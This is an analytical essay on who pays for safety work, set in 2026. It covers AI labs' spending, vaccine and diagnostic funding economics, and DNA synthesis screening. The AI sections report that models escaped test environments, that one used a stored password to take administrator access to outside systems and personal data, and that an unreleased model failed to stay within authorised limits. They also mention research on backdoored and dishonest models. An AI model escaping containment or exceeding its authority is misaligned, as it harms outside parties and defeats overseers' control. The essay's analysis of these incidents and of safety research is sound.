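| Reliability and filters against ordinary misuse | Customers and the developer | Yes |
| Filters against biological weapons | The public | Only a weaker version |
| Security and monitoring of agents | The developer, customers, and outsiders whose systems an agent might enter | Mostly, until customers object |
| Interpretability and dangerous-capability tests | The public and rival developers | On a small scale |
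| Delaying or withholding a model | The public | Only if the model would also fail customers |

Making a model reliable pays for itself even if customers don't pay extra for it. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that it may discover only after release what a model can do, and may then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". Testing before release reduces that expense. Filters against ordinary misuse also pay for themselves, since a shop that puts Claude on its website does not want it to insult shoppers or help them commit fraud.

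Filters against biological weapons reduce sales. Mowshowitz reprinted a reply in which Amodei described the problem to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Anthropic sets its filters to miss as few dangerous requests as possible, so they also block many harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive Claude is, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

This is hard to fix because dangerous questions are rare. Suppose that 10 in every million biology questions come from someone with bad intentions, and that a filter blocks nearly all of those but also 1 percent of the rest. For every million questions, it will block about 10 dangerous ones and 10,000 honest ones. The honest users may go to a competitor, while most of the people protected from a pandemic don't know that the filter exists. A firm unconcerned about catastrophe would still want some filter to avoid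 scandal, but it would choose one that blocked fewer honest questions.

Security is much easier to justify commercially. A thief who copied Claude's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run it without paying Anthropic. Monitoring agents also protects revenue, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that breaks into computer systems, even if the systems belong to someone else. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and reached an individual's personal data.

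But monitoring can also mean monitoring customers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to detect new kinds of cyberattack. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company acknowledged at the time that customers would dislike the policy and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead introduced an option to keep no data in August, and less than a month later Anthropic said it was working on an alternative, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

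Anthropic developed the new system with more than 100 customers and began introducing it in November. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. Software scans the data for signs of attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic. Anthropic cannot read the material behind the alert, and the customer decides how to respond. The system keeps some of the protection despite commercial pressure. It may work well when a criminal has stolen a customer's login, but it gives Anthropic much less information if the customer is the attacker.

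Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It has some commercial value, because engineers who understand why a model fails can fix it. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025. But much of the benefit goes to rivals who read the published results, and a method for detecting hidden motives in models is hard to sell to customers who have never encountered the problem.

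Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a weapon. A bad result gives the developer a reason to spend more or sell less, so a firm that cared only about money might prefer not to run the tests. Cyber tests are a partial exception. Criminals could misuse a model that can find unknown software flaws, but companies also want to use it to find the flaws in their own systems before criminals do.

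Anthropic's handling of Mythos illustrates how withholding a model can reduce a company's lead over its competitors. Amodei said that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited group of partners for defensive work. He thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Many of the people who benefited were customers of other companies, whose systems became more secure before criminals had similar tools.

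A delay like this could easily cost more than a safety team, though the lost revenue doesn't appear in an in-house safety budget. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, postponing it for a month costs $560 million in sales, before subtracting the cost of serving the extra customers. Anthropic's safety compute, by comparison, costs about $60 million a month. The 10 percent is a guess, but a plausible one, since Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter.

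### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

OpenAI first paused frontier training after an unreleased system escaped its isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause the following month, along with a shift of resources into safety. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨), a Chinese business-news report, adds that OpenAI put its largest training run on hold and moved many researchers and much computing power to alignment research and monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company already had a tool for detecting what a model intended to do. Using it on this test would have cost far less than the pause, but nobody did because the company had underestimated the system.

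The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found ways to escape isolation, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the faults before training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. Brotli's maintainers released a corrected version, so people with no connection to OpenAI benefited too.

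The September pause may have cost OpenAI roughly $300 million in idle compute. This estimate uses OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute for 2026, or $137 million a day, and assumes the pause left a fifth of it idle for 11 days. The fifth is a guess, and OpenAI presumably used some of the chips for other work, including the attacks on its own systems.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Commercial reasons alone may have been enough for OpenAI to hold it back, since the bank in the earlier example would refuse to buy an agent that exceeds its authority. The training pauses are similar, since an agent that breaks into Hugging Face during a test could break into a customer's systems after release.

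Anthropic's pauses also partly served its own interests. According to NDTV, it delayed the main training of a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. A company unconcerned about catastrophe might have done the same. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) after the escapes described above. It moved roughly 150 engineers, who would cost $150 million a year at the $1 million per person assumed earlier, although the move did not add to the payroll. Anthropic told investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

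In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The company had made that promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

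The old promise would have been most expensive when a competitor was ahead and a pause meant losing customers for good. A voluntary pause lets the company choose when to stop. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic held back Mythos when its leaders felt they were ahead. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits that pattern, because the company gave up a commitment that could have become ruinous and then accepted delays it could afford.

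### Mission, reputation, regulation or customers

Customer demand is the simplest explanation for most routine safety work, and it also explains why Anthropic softened its data policy within months. It does not explain the strict biology filters, since they drive customers away.

Concern about catastrophe explains the filters better. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Someone who believes this has a reason to give up some revenue. The founders can also act on such beliefs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the law requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose.

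Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is further evidence that the company has motives other than sales. It refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by ordering federal agencies to stop using them. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. This was a costly stand on principle, although it concerned how AI is used more than how to prevent accidents.

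Amodei cited several of these decisions as proof that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but he chose the examples himself. Mowshowitz accepts that they were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. He interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Amodei sounded much firmer on the day the shares began trading, when he promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe and not to give in to business pressure.

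That promise will be harder to keep now that employees can watch the share price. NPR reports an estimate that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its equity. A safety decision that lowered the price by 1 percent would cost them $2.3 billion on paper, or more than $400,000 each on average.

Reputation probably matters more in the OpenAI cases. A break-in at a well-known company frightens customers and politicians, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But a developer concerned about its reputation has less reason to fix a problem that nobody outside the company would discover.

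It is hard to tell whether a developer fears regulation or wants it. Amodei has supported a state safety law and argued that governments should have the power to block a model's release. A developer that intends to be careful anyway gains if the law makes its rivals careful too. But Anthropic also drafted a federal bill that, according to Mowshowitz, would have overridden much state law. Of the four explanations, customers best explain most of the spending, and mission best explains the unusual and expensive exceptions, at least while Anthropic can afford them.

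### The safetywashing objection

If safety work and product work overlap this much, a developer can present ordinary improvements as progress on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name. They statistically combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of general ability into one capability score per model. These scores captured about three-quarters of the variation in the results.

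Ren and colleagues then checked whether each safety benchmark (a standard test of some aspect of safety) ranked the models in the same order as the capability score did. Their measure was the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two tests rank five models identically, ρ is 1. If two neighbouring models swap places on one test, Σd² is 2 and ρ falls to 0.9. A value near zero means that the capability score barely predicts the order on the safety test.

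Scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with capability, so a developer could improve them by training a bigger model. One example was TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on tests of how well models resist attempts to defeat their safeguards were much less closely tied to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should concentrate on problems that greater capability does not solve by itself.

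A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a more capable model that gives less false medical advice is safer for patients. The correlation may also have another cause, since the companies with the most capable models tend to do the most safety training. But the objection still applies when deciding which safety work to fund. If the next model will be more truthful whether or not anybody funds truthfulness research, money spent on that research adds little.

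*MASK* (2025), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, supports the distinction. It establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Much of the apparent gain in truthfulness on older tests probably came from greater knowledge.

One of Anthropic's arguments makes the line even harder to draw. In 2023 its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox that the difficulty of experimenting on frontier models was badly holding back safety research. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* finds the same reasoning in Anthropic's draft prospectus, which argued that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. *Sleeper Agents* gives this some support. It found that hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models, which researchers without access to large models could not have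 learned. But if the argument were taken to its conclusion, almost all of Anthropic's research budget would count as safety spending.

### What the law requires developers to spend

Legal duties could make developers fund work that customers won't pay for. The strongest current law, the European Union's AI Act, applies extra duties to the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test for serious risks, reduce those they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

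Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the year to September at $35 billion, so the maximum fine would be slightly more than $1 billion, about as much as Anthropic's estimated annual safety budget. Even a 1 in 20 chance of that fine is an expected loss of over $50 million, which can justify an expensive precaution, as the threat of closure can at a nuclear plant. But the Act sets no minimum budget and leaves developers much of the decision about how much testing is enough, so a regulator will find it much easier to punish a company for doing no tests than for doing mediocre ones.

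California's SB 53 is weaker. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the law, developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks but have flexibility in how they carry it out. They must also report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 15 minutes over the year to September. The models that escaped during tests in 2026 were ones used only internally, and Calvin complains that Anthropic's framework for complying with the law contains nothing binding about such models.

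Illinois has an audit law. An audit requirement forces a developer to pay for the audit and keep records that somebody can check, which makes empty promises riskier. It doesn't by itself make the developer run more experiments or hire more safety researchers.

The White House accord of September 2026 has even less force. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that stops paying its auditor will not owe a fine, though its reputation may suffer.

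## Vaccines and diagnostics: why companies wait for a government buyer

Customers cover much of an AI developer's safety spending, but a vaccine against a disease that may never spread has no customers until an outbreak begins. The amount a government or charity must pay to make up for the missing sales depends on the chance of an outbreak, the price of a dose and the cost of development.

### The expected profit on a vaccine that may never sell

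The company's expected profit is

E = a · T · o · D · (P − c) − K

K is the cost of developing the vaccine, and a is the chance that development succeeds. o is the chance of an outbreak in any year, and D is the number of doses the company would sell during an outbreak. P is the price of a dose, and c is the cost of making it. T converts a yearly income into a lump sum. At 10 percent interest, $1 a year for 15 years is worth $7.60 at the outset, so T is 7.6.

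The revenue terms are multiplied together, so a single very small one can make the project unprofitable. In *Financing Vaccines for Global Health Security*, Vu, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated these terms for nine diseases that had no approved vaccine at the time. They based demand on past outbreaks and prices on what rich, middle-income and poor countries pay for existing vaccines. The table gives their figures for six of these diseases.

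| Disease | Chance of an outbreak in a year | Doses sold in an outbreak | Price per dose | Expected sales per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lassa fever | 100% | 2,400,000 | $1.97 | $4,728,000 |
| Zika | 4% | 6,000,000 | $5.55 | $1,332,000 |
| Chikungunya | 11% | 2,094,400 | $5.55 | $1,278,600 |
| MERS | 40% | 4,000 | $46.12 | $73,800 |
| SARS | 7% | 97,200 | $5.55 | $37,800 |
| Nipah | 16% | 1,000 | $5.55 | $900 |

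Lassa fever, which breaks out in West Africa every year, has the largest market. Even if the doses cost nothing to make, sales of $4.7 million a year would be worth only $36 million to the company on the day of approval. Vu and colleagues put the development cost at $250 million and the chance of approval at 32 percent, so the company's expected income is $11.5 million and its expected loss is almost $240 million.

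MERS, a coronavirus disease found mainly in the Middle East, affects richer countries than Lassa does, so the assumed vaccine price is 23 times as high. But a company would sell only 4,000 doses in an outbreak, and expected sales revenue is less than many companies pay one scientist. No plausible price would let a MERS vaccine break even. A Lassa vaccine would break even at about $43 a dose, slightly less than the assumed MERS price, but most of the people who need it live in countries that pay about $2.

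These estimates leave out a pandemic, the outcome a hopeful investor would care about most. The SARS row, for example, assumes an outbreak of about 8,000 cases, as in 2003. If there were instead a 1 percent chance each year of a pandemic in which the company sold a billion courses of vaccine at a profit of $30 each, the expected profit would be $300 million a year. Multiplying that by T and a gives about $730 million, nearly three times the development cost.

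Preparing for a pandemic could be profitable if a company knew which virus would cause it. If 25 families of virus were equally likely to be the cause, a vaccine against one family would earn an expected $12 million a year, with a present value of only $29 million at the start, and rivals would take part of that.

Governments are unlikely to pay a company enough in an emergency to make up for the quiet years. Glennerster, Che and colleagues argue in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that political and social pressure keeps governments from paying a lucrative price during a pandemic, when many people find profit repugnant. Covid vaccines sold for less than $60 a course in 2022. The pressure on governments holds P down in the years when D is large, and companies know this when they decide whether to begin.

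### A simulated fund of 141 vaccines

Investors usually manage the risk of individual projects by buying many of them. Vu and colleagues simulated a "megafund" that would sell bonds and shares, spend the money on 141 early-stage vaccine projects for the nine diseases, and repay investors from vaccine sales. They took the projects from a list compiled for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that pays for epidemic vaccines with money from governments and charities.

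At $250 million for each of its 141 vaccine projects, the fund needs $35.25 billion. This pays for five years of development, through the second of three phases of human trials, which about 45 of the vaccines complete. In the case closest to industry averages, each of these then earns $1 million a year, worth $7.6 million as a lump sum. Together, the 45 are worth about $340 million, so investors lose 99 percent of their money, an average return of −61.1 percent a year.

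Even this estimate may be too generous. 45 vaccines earning $1 million each would bring in $45 million, but expected sales for all nine diseases total only $7.7 million a year. Several of the vaccines would also compete for the same patients, and the $250 million doesn't cover the final and largest phase of trials. The estimate does leave out the chance of a pandemic, which would raise expected sales, but that chance is small for most of the nine diseases.

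Owning many projects makes the result more predictable but does not raise the average return. If each project is expected to lose money, a fund that owns many of them is more certain to lose money. A large drug company couldn't easily absorb the loss either. Vu and colleagues calculated that adding the portfolio to a typical top-ten firm would lower its annual return from 11.1 percent to −8.6 percent.

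The simulation also tested a government guarantee that covers half of the investors' money. This improves the return to −12.6 percent a year, but investors still lose about half their money over five years, because the guarantee returns one half and the vaccines earn back almost none of the other half. The government would have paid about $17 billion.

To break even, each successful vaccine must be worth $772 million. (A caption in the paper describes this as annual profit, but the calculations treat it as a lump sum.) The figure follows almost directly from the assumptions, since $250 million divided by 32 percent is $781 million. Reaching $772 million through sales alone would require about 100 times the assumed prices.

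A government promise to buy vaccines could let developers break even, meaning a return of zero. If a government guaranteed to buy $150 million of each successful vaccine every year for 15 years, the promise would be worth $1.14 billion after discounting. The United States has made similar commitments, of $100 million to $200 million a year, for vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and some strains of influenza. At best, the promise would yield about 8 percent a year, below the 10 percent that Vu and colleagues use as the cost of capital. Reaching 10 percent would take about $163 million a year.

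The number of promises is a bigger difficulty. If governments made one for each of the 45 successes, they would owe $6.8 billion a year. A government would more likely want one vaccine per disease, which would cost $1.35 billion a year for all nine. By the same arithmetic, a single promise could support only about three projects per disease before investors expected to lose money. Three projects would have a 69 percent chance of producing at least one vaccine if they succeed or fail independently. To get better odds, governments would have to pay more or fund some of the failures directly.

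Vu and colleagues also propose a subscription in which the G7 governments would pay $12.08 per person per year for five years, or about $9.3 billion a year, to fund all 141 projects whether or not anybody needs the vaccines. The United States' share would be 0.15 percent of its health spending. The subscription covers only development, and stockpiles would cost extra.

*The Challenging Economics of Vaccine Development in the Age of COVID-19* (2020) reports that 11 of the 12 cancer drugs approved in the United States in 2012 cost more than $100,000 a year. Vaccines cost about as much to develop as cancer drugs and are far more likely to succeed, so scientific risk is a poor explanation for the lack of investment in vaccines.

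### What a vaccine is worth to everyone else

This matters because epidemic vaccines are worth more to society than to their makers. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates what future pandemics will cost the world, starting from a record of 476 epidemics since 1600. Detectable epidemics occurred in 7 of the last 20 years of the data, and slightly less than 3 percent of epidemics are as severe as Covid-19, so the chance of another on that scale is about 1 percent a year.

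They then added up the deaths, lost output and lost schooling that pandemics of each size would cause. The expected loss is $712 billion a year, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from deaths, valued at $1.3 million each. That value reflects how much people will typically pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Under different assumptions, the expected annual loss ranges from $350 billion to more than $2.1 trillion.

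In the later chapter, Glennerster and colleagues also cite forecasts of two or three pandemics as bad as Covid-19 every century, which would raise the estimate. The estimate is also low because the main calculation excludes anything worse than the 1918 influenza, including the engineered pandemics that worry many researchers most.

The most quoted comparison in this literature is between the social value of a course of Covid vaccine and what the companies received for it. A group that included Glennerster, Snyder and Michael Kremer estimated the social value in 2021. The later chapter gives the figure as $6,200, of which the companies received less than 1 percent.

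Companies needed far less than $6,200. Pfizer earned more than $36 billion from its Covid vaccine in 2021 at the prices governments paid, and it was eager to sell more. The social value is high for courses that arrive early, while the virus is still spreading fast, and much lower for the last course made.

But the gap does explain why companies invest too little in speed. Glennerster and colleagues report that having capacity to make 1.5 billion courses a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion. A contract that pays the same for a dose in September as in June gives a company little reason to build the extra factory needed to deliver sooner. Companies have even less reason to build it before a pandemic, when they have no contract at all.

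They therefore propose that governments build the capacity in advance, for $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards. That capacity would be enough to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months. They expect a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting for a pandemic to begin.

Governments hold back partly because each can hope to benefit from the others' spending, since a country with its own factories leaves more doses for everyone else. But according to the calculation, the United States would gain $61 billion even if it acted alone, so free riding can't be the whole explanation. Politicians' reluctance to spend billions preparing for an event that probably won't happen before the next election may be just as important.

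### Why platforms are a partial exception

A vaccine platform is a method for making vaccines against many diseases. An mRNA vaccine, for example, carries genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. To target a new virus, the company changes the instructions and reuses the rest, including much of the factory and what it learned from earlier trials.

A vaccine platform changes the formula in two ways. A platform that worked against every family of viruses would have all of the pandemic's expected profit, while the single-family vaccine in the example above had only a twenty-fifth of it, because the company had to guess the family. The company can also use the platform between pandemics for products that people buy every year, such as seasonal influenza vaccines, and perhaps for much more profitable cancer treatments.

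Private investors paid for much of the early work on mRNA, with other diseases in mind. AstraZeneca paid Moderna $240 million in 2013 for the right to develop mRNA treatments for heart disease and cancer, among other conditions. Moderna raised about $600 million more when it went public in 2018. BioNTech, the German company behind Pfizer's vaccine, had worked mainly on cancer.

The US government spent far more on mRNA Covid vaccines after the pandemic began than before it, mainly to buy doses. In a 2023 *BMJ* study, Hussain Lalani and colleagues counted $337 million of government investment in the science behind the vaccines before the pandemic, and $31.6 billion from January 2020 to March 2022. Of the later sum, $29.2 billion bought doses and $2.2 billion supported clinical trials.

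The totals give only a rough split between private and public funding of the platform. The American count leaves out other governments, such as Germany's, which granted BioNTech up to €375 million in 2020. Private investors also paid for many mRNA products unrelated to vaccines. It seems that private investors carried most of the risk before 2020 and that governments then provided nearly all the demand. Pfizer turned down American development money, but it had a $1.95 billion order for doses by July 2020, five months before the vaccine was authorised.

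A company also cannot keep all the benefits of platform research. Before the pandemic, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health found two small changes that hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. They were working on MERS and related viruses, for which the market was tiny. According to Monrad and colleagues, the Covid vaccines from Moderna, Pfizer, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson all used these changes. A company that paid for this work would have helped its competitors, and a funder who judged it only as a MERS project would have badly undervalued it.

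Better technology does not remove the need for a buyer either. *Accelerating Vaccine Innovation for Emerging Infectious Diseases via Parallel Discovery*, a later study from the same line of research as the megafund, simulated a portfolio of 120 mRNA vaccines. Investors in the simulation still lost about 6 percent a year, which is much better than −61 percent, but no pension fund would choose an investment that is expected to lose money.

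### What happened when the United States stopped paying

In 2024 and early 2025, the American government was the main buyer of preparations for a bird flu pandemic. It awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 to develop an mRNA vaccine against H5 influenza, which has spread widely in poultry and occasionally infects farm workers. It added $590 million in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

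The Department of Health and Human Services cancelled both awards in May 2025. Its communications director said that further investment was not scientifically or ethically justified and called mRNA technology under-tested, according to Ta Nea's *Παγκόσμια δοκιμή για το πρώτο mRNA εμβόλιο πανδημικής γρίπης των πτηνών* (2026). In August the department ended about $500 million of further mRNA contracts with companies including Moderna, Pfizer and AstraZeneca, according to BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* (2026). Those contracts came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the American agency that pays for vaccines, drugs and tests against epidemics and biological attacks. The two rounds of cancellations total nearly $1.3 billion, though the companies had presumably already received some of that money.

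The department's two main arguments, quoted in HealthDay's *Moderna Starts Large Bird Flu Study Despite Earlier HHS Funding Loss* (2026), were that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against infection with respiratory viruses that mutate, and that the companies had already received massive subsidies. Protection against Covid infection faded, but the vaccines prevented many deaths. The main advantage of mRNA vaccines in a pandemic is that companies can make them quickly.

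The argument about subsidies is harder to dismiss, because public money achieves little if a company would have spent its own anyway. What happened to Moderna's bird flu vaccine suggests that the company would not have. Losing the funding delayed the final trial, which went ahead only with a new outside funder, CEPI. In December 2025, CEPI announced that it would pay up to $54.3 million, about 7 percent of the cancelled awards.

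Moderna (2026) announced in April that it had given the first doses in a trial of about 4,000 adults. Roughly three-quarters of the participants will be in the United Kingdom, where two public health bodies are supporting the trial. According to Ta Nea, the main phase should end in January 2027. In an earlier trial of about 300 adults, nearly 98 percent reached antibody levels that researchers consider protective.

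Moderna also plans to support its application with results from its seasonal influenza vaccine trial. This is an example of the platform argument, in which yearly sales of one product help pay for evidence about another that may never sell.

Moderna reduced its work on infectious diseases and wound down large trials of respiratory vaccines. It lost $2.8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $1.9 billion, according to results published in February 2026. Its research spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $583 million, 27 percent less than a year earlier. In its November 2026 results, Moderna attributed the fall mainly to the end of late-stage infectious disease trials, along with cost savings. The lost contracts can't account for all of this, because demand for Covid vaccines had been shrinking for years.

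By late 2026 Moderna's prospects had improved. The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved its seasonal flu vaccine on 5 August after initially refusing to review it. A cancer vaccine Moderna developed with Merck then succeeded in a large trial against melanoma, a skin cancer. The company made a $162 million profit in the third quarter and, according to BioSpace's *Moderna enjoys stable vaccine sales thanks to global COVID uptake*, plans to enter the cancer market in 2027.

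The recovery came from products with regular customers, so it does not replace the cancelled pandemic contracts. It still keeps factories running and scientists employed, which may help more in the next pandemic than one stockpile of bird flu vaccine. But a company that earns most of its money from cancer products will naturally assign its best people to them.

Foreign governments also have a larger role than before. Moderna has long-term agreements with the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and deliveries under such agreements helped raise its third-quarter sales. In a pandemic, its contract with CEPI requires it to reserve 20 percent of its bird flu vaccine capacity for poorer countries at affordable prices. The sums that these other public buyers have announced for bird flu are much smaller than those Moderna lost.

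The American cuts went well beyond mRNA. In Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm*, Erin Abramsohn, a former official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates that the government has ended or suspended $2.3 billion in research grants related to Covid, vaccines and pandemic preparedness since January 2025. She also counts $11.4 billion withdrawn from states and local communities. That money was meant for pandemic response, so only part of it would have helped prepare for a new disease.

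### Tests sell out, then stop selling

Diagnostic tests are easier to develop than vaccines. Once scientists publish a virus's genetic sequence, a company can design a test within weeks, and the trials are much smaller. K is therefore lower and a is higher, but the other terms in the formula are as unfavorable as they are for vaccines. Demand arrives all at once and then disappears, while the company must keep paying for the factory.

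Cue Health, a Californian company, made a small device that detected Covid's genetic material at home. In October 2020 the American government agreed to pay it $481 million to expand production and supply tests. The company's revenue reached $618 million in 2021, then fell to $483 million in 2022 and $71 million in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy in May 2024 and laid off its staff. Besides falling demand, the company faced an FDA warning, issued to the public earlier that month, that its tests might give false results.

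In November 2020, Lucira Health's Covid test became the first that the FDA authorised for use entirely at home. As Covid sales weakened, the company bet on a test that could detect both Covid and influenza. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2023, blaming the long wait for authorisation, and the FDA authorised the test two days later. Pfizer bought the business for about $36 million. Lucira might have survived if the FDA had acted sooner, but with one product and no reserve buyer, it could not wait a few more months.

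Larger firms survived because they sold other products. Abbott's sales of Covid tests fell from $8.4 billion in 2022 to $1.6 billion in 2023 and about $750 million in 2024, but it also sells heart devices, glucose monitors and baby formula. This diversification did not protect the supply of tests, however. The *New York Times* reported that in the summer of 2021, when infections were low, Abbott had workers in Maine destroy test materials and laid off many of the workers. Abbott said the materials were near the end of their useful life. Within months, new variants spread and pharmacies ran out of tests.

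Closing a factory between waves can be the right choice for shareholders. Suppose keeping a test factory ready costs $20 million a year and an emergency comes once in 25 years. The company would then need $500 million of extra profit from the emergency just to cover the upkeep. Cue's revenue in its best year, before costs, was only slightly more than that.

Governments can pay for the upkeep instead. In September 2023, the US government gave 12 domestic manufacturers $600 million to keep production lines going and supply about 200 million tests, or $3 per test. That year, the European Commission arranged to pay about €160 million a year to keep factories ready to make 325 million doses of vaccine, or about €0.50 a dose. The price is low because most of the money buys the option to order doses, and the Commission will pay separately for any it orders.

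Idle vaccine factories cost their owners money too. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Moderna reported a $23 million charge for unused manufacturing capacity. It also reported income from "stand-ready manufacturing", so it does not bear the whole cost of being prepared.

### Push and pull funding

Governments and charities can make the investment more attractive to the company in two ways. Push funding is paid in advance and reduces K, while pull funding is paid for the finished product and replaces uncertain sales with a known sum.

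CEPI's agreement with Moderna is push funding. The $54.3 million supports the trial and the work needed for approval, and Moderna receives it whether or not the vaccine succeeds. CEPI therefore takes on the risk that the vaccine fails, but Moderna could still end up with a successful vaccine that nobody buys.

BARDA's anthrax contract with Emergent BioSolutions, an American vaccine maker, is mostly pull funding. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that a terrorist could spread, and a vaccine for it has almost no ordinary market. Emergent BioSolutions (2026) announced in September that BARDA would pay about $24 million for another supply. The underlying contract dates from 2016, seven years before the FDA approved the vaccine, so Emergent could finish the work knowing it had a customer. The contract also paid for part of the development, and many agreements mix the two kinds of funding this way.

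In the megafund simulation, push and pull funding cost about the same on average. Push funding for all 141 projects would cost $35.25 billion, while pull funding of $772 million for each of 45 successes would cost $34.7 billion. The two approaches differ in who bears the loss when a project fails and who decides which projects are worth trying.

Glennerster and colleagues favour pull funding when the buyer can describe the product it wants, such as a Lassa vaccine, but doesn't know who can make it. Companies then have a reason to drop weak projects early, because a failure earns them nothing. The researchers favour push funding for basic research and platforms, where nobody can describe the product in advance and the results help many companies.

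A vaccine that stops an outbreak early sells few doses, so Monrad and colleagues recommend that buyers who commit in advance tie the payment to the value of having the vaccine at all rather than to the number of doses. A fixed yearly payment, like the subscription in the megafund study, does this.

But with pull funding, a company must also believe that the government will keep its promise for many years. The purchase promise in the megafund study runs for 15 years, almost four American presidential terms. If a company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the government will cancel permanently, the value of $150 million a year falls from $1.14 billion to about $640 million. That is below break-even, so the company would not start, even though the government intended to pay.

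The 2025 cancellations probably deepened these doubts, including among companies that don't make mRNA vaccines. A government can reduce them by paying more upfront or agreeing to a large penalty if it withdraws. It can also buy products for a threat that successive administrations take seriously. Moderna's first bird flu award lasted ten months, while Emergent was still receiving orders under its anthrax contract after ten years.

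## DNA synthesis screening and other protection against engineered pandemics

DNA synthesis screening means that companies that make DNA to order check the orders, and the people who place them, before making or shipping anything dangerous. Screening costs very little compared with developing a vaccine, yet many companies still skip it. DNA companies have steady customers, unlike makers of epidemic vaccines, but few of those customers would pay extra to have other people's orders checked.

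### How screening works

A laboratory orders DNA online by sending a synthesis company a sequence, a string of letters that stand for DNA's four building blocks. Software compares the string with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, the company can make the DNA.

If the software finds a match, a trained biologist examines it. Some matches are false alarms, since harmless microbes share genes with dangerous relatives, and vaccine researchers often have good reasons to order part of a virus. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the company next investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. It may read the customer's publications, confirm that the institution employs the customer and search sanctions lists. The company then fills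 the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record. Many companies also check new customers whose orders raise no alarm.

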